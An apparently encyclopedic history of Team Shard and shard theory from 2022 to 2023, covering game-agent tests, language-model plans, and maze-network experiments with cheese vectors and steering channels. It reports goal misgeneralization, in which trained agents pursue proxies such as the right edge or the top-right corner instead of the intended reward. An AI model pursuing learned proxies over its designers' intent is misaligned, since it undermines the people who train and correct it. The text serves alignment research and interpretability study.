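# Team Shard in the MATS program under Alex Turner, 2022 to 2023

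## Shard theory and the first Team Shard, summer 2022

Team Shard is a small research group in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. It formed in the summer of 2022 around shard theory, an account of how people and trained AI systems acquire their values. Its first members set out to test the theory on game-playing agents and language models. From the following winter, the name referred to a group under Alex Turner, one of the theory's two originators, that worked on changing a neural network's behavior by altering its internal workings.

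Both groups worked inside MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars), a program that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran it at the time, so it was called SERI MATS until 2023. Applicants apply to particular mentors, who write their own selection questions. The scholars a mentor accepts form that mentor's "stream" and work on the mentor's research agenda. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Z, 2022), which announced the summer round in April, listed six mentors, including the alignment researcher John Wentworth. According to *Dane Sherburn*, MATS's profile of a former scholar, the summer cohort had 31 scholars and seven mentors, and spent five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley, California.

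In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment, a signal called reward scores what happens, and training strengthens the computations that led to reward. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. A policy network is a neural network that takes in what the system observes and outputs probabilities for its next action. A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, and activations are the numbers the network computes along the way. Interpretability research tries to work out from these internals how a network does what it does. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes "mechanistic" interpretability as trying to reverse engineer a network into the algorithms that its weights carry out.

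### What shard theory holds

Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory in early 2022. Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University, and Turner was finishing a doctorate before becoming a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley later that year. They thought a trained mind has no single goal, and they were unhappy that alignment arguments usually start by asking what an advanced AI's goal will be. In their view, training produces many separate influences on a mind's decisions, each active in situations like those in which reward once strengthened it. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) calls these "contextually activated influences on decision-making" shards.

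David Udell's August 2022 overview, *Shard Theory*, gave the example of a baby whose first movements are close to random. Eventually a lollipop touches the baby's tongue, the sugar activates inborn reward circuitry, and that circuitry strengthens whatever the brain was computing in the moments before. Most of those computations are noise that later experience will not strengthen again. But one may have been "reach when there is a red disk in the middle of view", which tends to lead to more lollipops and gets stronger with each success. If crying brings the lollipop closer, crying becomes part of the sequence. The baby ends up with a tendency to seek lollipops that is strong when one is in sight and mostly inactive otherwise.

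Most adults know that heroin would set off their reward circuitry and stay away from it anyway, which is hard to explain if a mind has one fixed goal of getting as much reward as possible. Udell's explanation was that people foresee what heroin would do to everything else they value, and their existing shards steer them away from it. Pope told the podcast AXRP in 2023 that neither people nor AI systems have fixed goals. He said his own goal at that moment was to explain himself well and not look stupid, and that he was not choosing each word for its effect on the long-term future.

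Shard theory depends on the claim that the genome cannot hardcode most values in the brain, because it contains no information about where a concept such as friendship will end up there. Readers objected that political attitudes are heritable according to twin studies. One reply was that genes could influence how the brain learns without specifying what it learns, which reconciles the theory with those studies but makes it harder to test on people. *Shard Theory Is It True for Humans*, a later comparison with psychology and neuroscience, found that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences that may make value-learning less local. The largest of the gaps listed in Udell's overview was that simple inborn reward circuitry does not explain why people get better over a lifetime at learning from their mistakes. Udell also thought that the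 whole attempt would probably not succeed.

### The group in Wentworth's stream

Turner was not yet a MATS mentor. He and Pope joined the mentor list for the next round, according to *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort*. That summer, the MATS work on shard theory took place in Wentworth's stream. *Team Shard Status Report* (Udell, 2022), dated August 9, named Udell, Michael Einhorn and Pope as the core members. It also described a looser circle, much of it in Berkeley, but was vague and joking about who belonged. The acknowledgments in the group's posts suggest who was in that circle or near it. Turner, Logan Smith, Charles Foster and Steve Byrnes commented on the overview, and Garrett Baker and Thomas Kwa discussed related ideas.

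Udell told readers that the status report was a quick write-up after a month's work. It set out a three-part plan. The group would explain shard theory and register its predictions in advance. It would train reinforcement-learning agents and check what they came to value against those predictions. It would also build interpretability tools, starting with language models fine-tuned on text about values, so that later experiments could examine values inside a network directly. In Udell's best case, the group would learn to instill chosen values in an agent by varying when the agent received reward.

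### Minecraft and CoinRun

The main prediction was that a simple agent learns to pursue many proxies at once, where a proxy is anything that reliably accompanied reward during training. The rival views were that an agent learns to pursue reward itself, or that it settles on a single proxy more or less at random. These possibilities look the same in training because reward and its proxies occur together, so an experimenter has to change the situation until they no longer do.

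Karolis Ramanauskas, a University of Bath researcher who worked on *BEDD*, a Minecraft benchmark by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, had already done this in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools from them. He used an agent that OpenAI had trained to imitate 70,000 hours of video of people playing, and then trained with reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe, which it managed in 2.5% of ten-minute games. A player has to gather wood, stone and iron and make several lesser tools before making the pickaxe, so nobody can tell from ordinary play whether the agent values only the pickaxe or has come to value the steps as well. Ramanauskas gave the agent a full stack of diamonds at the start, and it still punched trees, which is how a player gets wood, and made the basic tools. Udell counted this as evidence for theories on which an agent comes to value the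 steps toward a goal as well as the goal itself.

Udell also named two confounds. OpenAI had given the agent a smaller reward for each item along the way, so collecting wood had itself earned reward in training. The agent was also not very capable, so it may just have been flailing. Udell wrote that even without these problems, the result would have been only a single bit of evidence.

Another difficulty is that making a diamond pickaxe in the game takes three diamonds, two sticks and a crafting table, and the sticks and table are made from wood. An agent that had only diamonds and cared only about diamond pickaxes would also start with a tree, so any evidence lies in the basic tools the actual agent made afterwards.

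Later work on the same agent gives more reason for caution. Jucys and colleagues gave it enough logs at the start to build a crafting table. On the first try it opened its inventory, dropped the logs and went looking for trees, much like in the diamond result. This did not happen again until more than 500 episodes later, and in most of the other episodes the agent used the logs sensibly. In another trial they gave it an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. It went for the tree the first time and the ore the second. They advise treating such trials as anecdotes. Udell did not report how many times the diamond test was run, so the result could have been a settled habit or a fluke.

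The Minecraft agent was hard to run and harder to retrain, so the group turned to CoinRun, a two-dimensional game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin at the right end of the level. By August it had an agent that played well. The next step was to put the agent in unfamiliar levels and see what it went for. It might value only the coins, a few of the proxies for getting coins, or all of those proxies. Udell mostly bet on all of them, and wrote that finding the agent to value only the coins would very nearly falsify shard theory. To test whether the agent valued something, the group would check whether it made a detour for it, giving up progress toward one proxy to reach another.

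A reader asked whether the middle outcome, a handful of proxies, had already been reported in the literature. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had reported it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained CoinRun agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved the coin. The agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end. Udell conceded that the group had not thought enough about this result when planning.

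The result is mixed evidence for shard theory. It counts against the idea that an agent simply learns to want whatever earned it reward. But it also counts against the bet on all the proxies, since touching the coin predicted reward perfectly in training and the agent mostly ran past it. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The real agent missed it less often, so it may have had a weak tendency to go for the coin alongside its strong tendency to go right.

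Small changes in training also shifted the balance. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at getting it. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a replication from October 2022, showed that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level would then collect them anywhere in the level. Udell had wanted to map this kind of relationship between training conditions and the resulting values.

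That ambition was also Udell's answer to readers who asked what was new about shard theory. Alignment researchers already discussed mesa-optimizers, trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, and worried that the goal would be a proxy for the one their trainers intended. Udell replied that most of them expect little predictable pattern in which proxies a system learns, whereas Team Shard was betting that there is a good deal of pattern to find. By this answer, the theory's value depends on whether it can predict what particular agents will learn.

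A more serious objection was that these agents were too weak to test the theory. One reader wrote that anyone in machine learning would expect a simple agent to follow rough rules of thumb. If shard theory is false, it will be because smarter systems drop the proxies they learned early on and aim at something else. The detour test does not answer this objection, because an agent with no planning ability and a rule like "go to the nearest shiny thing" would make detours too. Within weeks Udell had partly accepted the objection, writing that the Minecraft agents were too incompetent for anyone to tell whether their behavior reflected a value or a mistake. Very small worlds that an agent could master were no better, because what it learned there was unlikely to carry over to larger models.

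### Language models and the alignment scheme

The group's interpretability work began with a replication of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), usually known as ROME after the editing method it introduced. The paper uses causal tracing to find where a language model stores a fact. Researchers first run the model on a prompt about, say, the location of the Eiffel Tower. They then scramble the model's input for the tower so that it no longer answers "Paris", and restore the original activations one place at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. ROME then changes the fact by editing the weights at that place.

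Udell reported that the group had reproduced some of the core results on a GPT-style model. A model fine-tuned on sentences about values also seemed to store facts about those sentences in the same place as facts about cities and towers. The report gave no figures. Even if correct, the finding falls short of locating a value, because a model can store a fact about honesty without honesty influencing what it does. The ROME paper covered only factual associations, not logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. One reader of the status report remarked that seeing where a model recalls an object's properties was a long way from editing a reward proxy out of the model.

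By the time Udell was answering comments on the report, the group was dropping CoinRun for text adventures, games in which the player reads descriptions and types commands. The player would be a language model tuned by reinforcement learning. Udell wrote later in August, in *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme*, that the group was switching because a model that has to write out its reasoning between moves gives an observer far more information than a character running left or right. The group was trying to get GPT-J, an openly available language model, to play Microsoft's TextWorld. The weaker GPT-2 had been no use because it tended to make up moves, such as announcing that it had succeeded in getting the gold out of the locked box.

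The scheme was very ambitious. Researchers would first work out how training produces values, then develop tools for reading those values from a model's written chain of thought. They would then instill a chosen value, such as niceness or corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), in a powerful language model, and leave the rest of the alignment problem to researchers using that model. Udell admitted that the first two steps contain almost all of the original problem. The tools were called Guiding Externalized Monologues, and the idea was to train a model to think aloud and then make sure that its decisions actually depended on what it had written. Interpretability was therefore a main part of the plan months before Turner's stream turned to experiments on the insides of networks.

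A long comment on *The Shard Theory Alignment Scheme* criticized this part of it. The commenter doubted that a model represents its values in anything like natural language, thought behavior too uninformative to build a theory on, and recommended using toy models and studying their internal representations. Udell agreed that a lot of computation would stay hidden, and said the group would use every other interpretability tool it could, including causal tracing. The commenter's advice is close to what Turner's stream did the next year with a small maze-solving network.

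The explanation of the theory was the only one of the plan's three parts that was clearly published, in Udell's overview on August 11 and Turner and Pope's own long essay in early September. No results from the CoinRun agent, the ROME replication or the text adventures seem to have come out. Udell posted about AI childhoods, entrepreneurship and set theory that autumn and winter.

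## Turner's stream in winter 2022–23: members, methods and the turn to experiments

Turner's stream was part of the next round, MATS 3.0, which was much bigger than the summer round, with 58 scholars and 17 mentors by MATS's count. SERI MATS announced that applicants had until October 24, 2022 to answer each mentor's selection questions, and warned that some were hard.

Scholars began with six weeks of remote training in November and December, at 10 to 20 hours a week. Some then worked full-time in Berkeley for eight weeks, from January 3 to February 24, 2023, with a possible two-month extension. Mentors met their scholars for one or two hours a week and chose the first research directions, but the program expected scholars to become more independent over time. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's long-term future, paid stipends of $6,000 for the training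 and $16,000 for the Berkeley phase.

It is unclear whether Pope, who was also on the mentor list, ran his own stream. The announcement named 17 mentors, the same number that MATS gives for the finished round, so perhaps everyone listed took part. But in the first write-up of the main project in Turner's stream, the group mentioned Pope only to thank him for helpful conversations.

The Long-Term Future Fund also paid for the stream's work more directly. Its grant report, *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists a March 2023 grant of $115,411 to Turner and his team for stipends, travel and office space for five people. In April the fund approved another $220,000 for Turner to spend a year on shard theory and on interpreting reinforcement-learning systems, but it had not yet paid this out when the report appeared. *Alexander Turner*, a page from the same grantmaking team's AI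 Risk Mitigation Fund, dates the award to January 1, 2023, but the Long-Term Future Fund's own report is probably more reliable.

Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the $220,000 grant, disagreed with most of Turner's research directions and was not very excited about shard theory. He still thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years, because Turner kept finding more of interest in those directions than Habryka had expected. The grant was therefore a bet on Turner as a researcher, and is little evidence for or against shard theory.

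### Who was in the stream

The stream's main project studied a neural network that moves a mouse through a maze toward a piece of cheese. Its members then moved on to steering GPT-2-XL, a language model. These were the main people involved:

| Member | Role | Contribution | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Mentor | Directed the maze project, thought of its two main ways of changing the agent's behavior, wrote code and the first post | Google DeepMind, November 2023 to 2026 |
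| Ulisse Mini | Scholar | Mapped the agent's preferred moves, built a maze editor, retrained networks | Co-author of the maze and language-model papers |
| Peli Grietzer | Scholar | Collected data, did the statistics, found a part of the network that tracks the cheese | Co-author of the maze paper |
| Lisa Thiergart | Scholar | Worked on steering GPT-2-XL, commented on a draft of the maze post | Research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then senior director at the SL5 task force |
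| Monte MacDiarmid | Sources differ | Wrote code for reading and changing activations, gave advice | Co-author of both papers |
| David Udell | Sources differ | Helped write the maze post | Co-author of the language-model paper |

The first write-up, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), came out on March 11. It lists Turner, Mini and Grietzer as the "core MATS team" and MacDiarmid and Udell as independent researchers. Turner has elsewhere counted MacDiarmid as part of his MATS team, but MATS names MacDiarmid only as a co-author. MATS does list Udell as a scholar in that round, alongside Thiergart and Mini.

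Both descriptions of Udell may be partly right. Udell had been a scholar in the summer, and Bergal and colleagues recorded that the Long-Term Future Fund awarded Udell $100,000 in October 2022 for a year's work "with Team Shard after SERI MATS". An independent grant would explain the label in the maze post, and MATS may have been crediting Udell as a former scholar. The March grant doesn't show who was a member, because the fund did not name the five people it covered.

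Thiergart is the only member of this cohort whose next job appears in Turner's list of where his scholars went. In a testimonial there, Thiergart credits Team Shard with providing a way into AI safety.

Turner joined Google DeepMind's scalable alignment team in November 2023 and kept mentoring in MATS. He left in 2026 after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose, without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he wrote that he had sent the lab's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight, but that nothing had come of it by the time Google signed. He was still a research scientist there when Fortune (2026) quoted his criticism of the deal on May 4. His resignation is recorded in the OECD's AI incident database, in an entry dated July 15 and titled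 *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026).

### Why Turner turned to experiments

The turn to experiments was mostly a change in Turner's own work, since the summer group had already tried them. He had proved 281 theorems for his doctoral thesis, much of which was about when optimal agents would seek power, and had then spent most of 2022 developing and defending shard theory.

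In October 2024 Turner gave three reasons for switching to empirical work at the end of 2022. AI was moving quickly and he wanted to make a concrete impact. He was emotionally tired of arguing with people on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. And Andrew Critch, another mentor announced for the winter round, had persuaded him that arguing on the internet wasn't very productive. As Turner remembered it, Critch told him that if he wanted people to adopt his ideas, he should do something they didn't know how to do, then tell them about shard theory when they asked how he had done it.

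Turner had given a different reason in 2023, during an argument about Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), which built on his theorems. They asked whether trained agents would tend to seek power, and assumed that training gives an agent a goal picked at random from all the goals that fit the rewards it received. Victoria Krakovna was also on the winter list of mentors.

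Turner objected that real agents do not learn goals in this way, and used the maze network as his example. The cheese had always been near the top-right corner in training, so the rewards did not constrain what the agent might want in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. Wanting to reach the bottom-left square in those mazes would also fit the training rewards. The agent often headed for the top-right corner and sometimes went for the cheese, and very few of the possible goals would lead it to do this. Turner said he had predicted this behavior by assuming that the agent would come to value obvious things that had accompanied reward.

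Another commenter replied that an agent with several influences on its decisions can still act as if it is maximizing some reward function, without having that function written down anywhere inside it. Turner answered that one can nearly always find such a function after the fact, and that what matters is which hypothesis predicts the behavior beforehand. One of the paper's two authors accepted that their assumption could not predict behavior in general, but said the paper only needed it to predict power-seeking.

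The same author asked Turner whether a shard is a policy, a utility function that applies only in some contexts, or some other kind of mathematical object. A later commenter complained more bluntly that Turner used words like "motivations" without defining them, which made it hard to tell whether shard theory even contradicted other views. Shards, the commenter suggested, might turn out to be small agents with utility functions, each active in certain situations. The commenter also thought it a bad sign that someone outside the team had written the clearest summary of the theory.

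Turner replied that only the hypothesis was informal, and that anyone could check the predictions he had made with it. But he agreed that shard theory needed more precision, and wrote that this was why he had proposed the maze project. He thought the previous few months had brought him closer to a mechanistic definition of an agent made of shards.

This reply was written at the time, in May or June 2023, while the three reasons were given in retrospect, in October 2024. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different projects. Someone who wants a better definition would study the network to find out what a shard is, while someone following Critch's advice would look for something impressive to do with it.

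The 2023 account is closer to the events, but Turner gave it while answering a demand for precision, so he had a reason to stress that motive. The group's writing from March fits Critch's advice better. The group described its grant project as "writing new motivations into a policy network", and asked in the maze post who cares about "some fancy theory" when you can try something interesting right away. Still, before the project began, Turner had proposed one behavioral experiment that tested a prediction of shard theory. Testing the theory was therefore part of the plan from early on, though there is less sign of an attempt to define it.

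A reply to a reader of the maze post hints at what a mechanistic definition of a shard might look like. It describes the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation" as the part of the network's computation that pulls the agent toward a place in the maze that tracks the cheese's position whenever cheese is present. This is much clearer than calling a shard an influence on decisions, but it covers only one drive in one small network and doesn't define a shard in a language model.

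Turner was reluctant to formalize the theory too early, partly because of his experience with his own theorems. He told Krakovna and Kramar that he regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on them, because they encouraged people to think of reward as the thing an agent wants. He thought a correct informal theory was better than an incorrect formal one. Habryka had a similar regret about that work, because its academic presentation had led people to overestimate what it showed. By October 2024 Turner had come to agree partly with his critics. He wished he had set out shard theory as a list of clear claims and called it a "frame" instead of a theory, and he hoped to supervise someone who would formalize it.

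### How the group worked

Langosco and colleagues, whose CoinRun agents had run past the coin, had also trained a range of maze agents. Turner's group studied the first of these it looked at, a network with 3.5 million parameters. Using an existing network let the group start on the internals at once, with an agent already known for pursuing the wrong thing in new mazes. But the network had some odd design features, such as 15 outputs for only five possible actions, because Langosco and colleagues had used the same design for every game. A bigger drawback is that studying one network is not enough to tell whether others trained in the same way would work the same way inside.

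Turner wanted quick experiments before any reading. The group wrote "Who cares about a lit review" in its maze post and reported that its first idea for editing the network had worked. The idea was to record the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtract the difference as the agent moved. Recent work on "truth vectors" in language models had inspired it. The group acknowledged in the post that other researchers had also used simple arithmetic on activations to change the style of sentences. An earlier literature review would probably have turned this up, though it might not have led the group to try the method on a mouse in a maze.

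The team divided the work by skill, but the parts depended on each other. Mini proposed drawing arrows on every square of a maze to show where the agent would tend to go next, and the group quickly corrected some of its ideas about the agent's behavior as a result. Mini also built an editor for moving the cheese and walls, and Turner built a display of the network's activations that updated with each change. Grietzer used these tools to examine the network piece by piece and found a part that marked where the cheese was. Grietzer also consulted a statistician about how to analyze the agent's choices.

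Members recorded their predictions in advance to guard against hindsight bias. In January 2023, after seeing the subtraction work on only a few mazes, Turner estimated a 60% chance that similar edits could quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining. He lowered this to 35% on March 4, because a few other vectors had failed on the maze agent, and raised it to 65% five days later after seeing new results and reading some related work. He later cited the original 60% as evidence of his foresight. It was a good early prediction, but the swings show how much his confidence depended on a handful of results.

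The group did not always follow this practice. Turner was so eager to find out whether changing one part of the network would redirect the mouse that he forgot to write down a prediction first. Expectations could also mislead the group. It expected the agent to have a cheese goal and a top-right goal, so for a while it dismissed behavior that fitted neither goal as exceptions.

### The prediction questionnaire

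Around the start of March 2023, before publishing any results, Turner invited outsiders to make predictions too. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, posted under the name TurnTrout, he described how the maze agent had been trained and asked readers for probabilities on dozens of questions. He promised to share the results however they turned out. The team did not publish its own answers at that point, so readers could not yet check them.

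Several questions concern "decision squares", where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. One is whether the mouse is more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese is closer in a straight line, after accounting for the number of steps needed to reach it. For an agent that plans the quickest route to reward, only the number of steps should matter, since it can't walk through walls. If straight-line distance also matters, the agent is probably reacting to how close the cheese looks, as shard theory would predict.

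The number of steps to the cheese could also matter because the agent picks its moves partly at random, so a longer path gives it more chances to stray. It might then reach distant cheese less often even if distance doesn't weaken its motivation. The questionnaire has an item for this possibility too.

Checking whether straight-line distance matters more than distance through the maze distinguishes a careful planner from an agent with rougher habits, but it is a weak test of shard theory in particular. One reader predicted that straight-line distance would matter more, while describing the agent as following simple rules such as "go to the right" and "when near the cheese navigate to it". Readers had raised the same problem about the summer group's game-playing agents.

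Another item concerns whether the group could edit the network's activations to make the mouse reach the cheese 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% less often, while reducing its success at reaching the top-right corner by no more than a quarter. The second condition matters because almost any serious damage to the network would stop the mouse from getting the cheese. If the edit leaves the rest of the mouse's behavior intact, its tendency to seek cheese is at least partly separate from its ability to solve mazes. One reader gave a 92% chance of the 50% reduction and a 55% chance of the 99% reduction.

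Readers disagreed much more about whether the group could steer the mouse to chosen places in most mazes by changing a small share of the network's activations. One reader put the chance that this was impossible at 75% and another put it at 7%, so the result would count heavily against one of these predictions.

The question most central to shard theory required readers to divide their probability among three descriptions of the agent: it has a single goal that it plans to reach, it has several goals that become active in different contexts, or it is something weirder than either. The first would make it a mesa-optimizer, and the second is shard theory's answer. The reader who had given 92% put 0.5% on a single goal and 99% on something weirder, and for several goals wrote only that it depended on the definition. Asked whether the group would conclude that the agent combined a cheese-seeking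 policy with a corner-seeking one, the same reader answered "conclude what you want". Nobody had said exactly what would count as a contextual goal, so the group would have to judge for itself whether its theory was right.

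## The maze experiments, January to October 2023

Turner's group studied a network that moves a mouse through a maze. It takes a 64×64-pixel image of the maze as input and has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an entire image. It has no memory, so it chooses each move from the current image alone. Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 mazes. The mouse started at the bottom left, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares, and reaching the cheese earned a reward and ended the episode.

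By the end of training the mouse got the cheese nearly every time, but heading for the top-right corner would have taken almost the same moves. Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere could show which of the two the network had learned to pursue. The group therefore concentrated on mazes with a decision square, where the mouse has to choose between the cheese and the corner. In those mazes it reached the cheese 69.1% of the time. Otherwise it mostly went toward the corner, though in some mazes it settled in a dead end before reaching it.

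### Predicting the mouse's choices

Grietzer fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from several factors, to the mouse's runs in 8,000 mazes. On 2,000 other mazes, it correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 83.3% of the time, compared with 69.1% for always guessing "yes". As *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reported in March, four distances helped predict the outcome. A negative coefficient means the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when the distance was greater.

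| Distance | Coefficient | Verdict in the April 2023 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right corner, straight line | −2.786 | Strong support |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | −1.084 | Strong support |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.623 | Weak support |
| Decision square to top-right corner, straight line | +1.326 | Statistical artifact |

The cheese's distance from the corner had the most effect on whether the mouse went for it. In one maze the mouse detoured four squares to get cheese, but in another it would not detour two squares for cheese farther from the corner. This fits shard theory fairly well, since the network was trained with cheese near the corner. But the same reasoning had led the group to expect that the mouse would be less likely to go for the cheese when the decision square was far from the corner, and the regression showed the opposite.

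Before the project began, Turner had used shard theory to predict the effect of the straight-line distance to the cheese. A reader warned that when factors are closely correlated, even the signs of their coefficients can be misleading. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese had a correlation of 0.886, so Grietzer redid the analysis in April. Removing the straight-line distance lowered accuracy only from 82.4% to 81.7%, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs it did not lower accuracy. The group called its procedure non-rigorous and its evidence for the effect weak. Turner said that in hindsight he would not have made the effect a headline result.

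The evidence that the number of steps mattered was stronger. When the group edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became less likely to turn toward the cheese. The group looked only at the first move from the decision square, so the result can't be due to a longer path giving the mouse more chances to stray.

The October 2023 paper, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, gave the straight-line effect more prominence again, as a sign that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. For the appendix, the group ran the regression on 13 of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, each with a different size of cheese region. The number of steps and the cheese's distance from the corner had negative coefficients in all 13. The straight-line distance to the cheese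 had a negative coefficient in nine, zero in three and a positive one in the last. Turner had predicted the straight-line effect in advance, but it was the least consistent of the three effects that survived the April analysis.

### Subtracting the cheese

The group's first edit to the network used the cheese vector, which is the network's activations in a maze with cheese minus its activations in the same maze without cheese. The March post explained the method with an imaginary network that has only two activations in its middle layer. When the mouse is at its starting square, the activations are (1, 3) with cheese in the maze and (0, 2) without it, so the cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1).

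At the starting square, subtracting the vector gives back (0, 2), which is what the network would have computed without the cheese. That alone would be trivial, but the group kept subtracting the same vector as the mouse moved through the maze. Suppose that at a later square the activations are (4, 2), and would be (2, 2) without the cheese. Subtracting the original vector gives (3, 1), which matches neither. Nothing guarantees that the network will then behave as if the cheese were gone, or even sensibly.

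The group subtracted the cheese vector, a list of 32,768 numbers, from the network's activations about halfway through the network. Across 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square. To check that the subtraction wasn't just damaging the network, the group added random numbers of similar size instead. The random numbers made the mouse's movements somewhat incoherent, whereas it still navigated competently with the cheese vector subtracted.

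Adding the vector did almost nothing, and a vector from one maze usually had no effect in another. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting cheese at one location, and that adding it makes no difference because the network already detects the cheese. If so, a vector should also transfer between mazes with cheese in the same place. It did, and it worked as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. With the vector subtracted, the mouse behaved exactly as it did without cheese in some mazes but differently in a few, so subtracting the vector is only roughly equivalent to removing the cheese.

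The method also worked on other networks. Turner had avoided looking at their results, and he put an 80% chance on the cheese vector visibly working in at least seven of the other 14. It worked in every network that went out of its way for cheese, although the result was ambiguous for the network trained with cheese in a 2×2 region and less clean for the 14×14 one. Turner judged this by looking at the mouse's preferred moves, but the results make it unlikely that the original finding was peculiar to the network the group had picked.

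### Channel 55

The layer the group edited has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly maps onto the maze. Grietzer looked through them and noticed that channel 55 was positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. Setting the channel to zero slightly weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese and seemed to change nothing else.

Turner then put a large positive number in one cell of the channel, changing one activation out of 32,768. The mouse often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. The method worked best when the target was toward the top right. When a reader who had answered the group's questionnaire asked how well the mouse could be steered to the far corners of the largest mazes, a team member's rough guess was 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, using about 11 activations.

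The group found ten more channels that appeared to follow the cheese as the group moved it around, which brought the total to 11. To test whether these channels carried only the cheese's location, the group replaced their activations with ones from a different maze. If they did, the swap should hardly affect the mouse's behavior when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, however different the walls were, but should change it when the cheese was somewhere else. The group did the same with 11 other channels for comparison, and measured the average change in the probabilities of the mouse's moves across 30 mazes.

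| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location mattered for the first set and not for the second, as the group had hoped. But Turner thought the results were weaker than they should have been if the hypothesis were true. Even with the cheese in the same place, replacing the cheese-tracking channels disturbed the mouse more than replacing the others. The group suggested that it had probably picked channels with generally large effects, and that averaging over every square hid big changes at the few squares that mattered.

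The October paper has a better test, which measures only the mouse's most likely move at the decision square. Across 200 mazes, that move changed 40% of the time when the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place. This is much stronger evidence that the channels mainly carry the cheese's location, though the 11% suggests that they also carry a little other information.

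### A second vector and the limits of steering

Someone on the team told Turner that if the method was as general as he hoped, the group should have found more than one vector in the maze network. He had tried and failed to find others in January. He gave himself a day to try again, and thought his first idea had a 30% chance of working. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse was more drawn to the top right when it could get closer to the extreme corner. Turner therefore opened a path to that corner, recorded the activations, and subtracted the activations for the original maze. Adding the resulting "top-right vector" in the middle of the network often sent the mouse to the corner, including in mazes where it had stopped short.

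The top-right vector from one maze often worked in others, although vectors from small mazes could send the mouse on strange paths in large ones. Turner could also add the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector and get both effects. But subtracting the top-right vector did not keep the mouse away from the corner, and adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse more drawn to cheese. Turner wrote that he did not know why. At 10 or 20 times the normal strength, the top-right vector stopped working as intended and could ruin the mouse's choice of moves.

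Mrinank Sharma and Austin Meek joined the original group for the October paper, which measured how well steering worked. For each target square, the group multiplied the probabilities of every correct move on the shortest path there, then took the *t*-th root of the product, where *t* is the number of steps, so that long and short paths could be compared. In 13×13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when they changed one activation in channel 55 and 0.695 when they changed one in each of the 11 channels.

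These figures are averages per step, not the chances of reaching the target square. If every correct move had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1.3% of the time, though it could also make a mistake and recover. The group removed the cheese from the maze for this test, so the figures don't show how well an edit works when real cheese is also present. Steering was harder in larger mazes and when the target was farther from the path to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the group had not found everything in the network that responds to cheese.

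The top-right vector was among the results that brought Turner's estimate for language models back up from 35% to 65% in March. After Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot altered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, Turner called himself "extremely prescient" and said he had put 60% on the technique being "a big deal for LLMs". The original 60% prediction he recorded was narrower. It was about removing or changing a model's values, and in March 2023 he had added that whether the technique would work well or reliably was another question. He did see very early that it might carry over to language models, but he had not given it a 60% chance of becoming important.

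### A motive or a belief?

The group thought it had found parts of a cheese shard. A reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it could be the network's belief about where the cheese is. If so, the group had tricked the mouse without changing what it wanted.

The team replied that several channels carry the cheese's location, and that each seems to set off a slightly different kind of cheese-seeking. Editing channel 42, for instance, affected a smaller part of the maze than editing channel 55. Turner added that any motivation has to be made of parts that are not themselves motivations, so looking closely at one part will always make the real motive seem to be elsewhere. The reader accepted this but doubted that changing beliefs would reliably control a smarter agent, because its plans could depend on those beliefs in complicated ways. Turner agreed, and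 said he was more interested in how learned motivations are structured.

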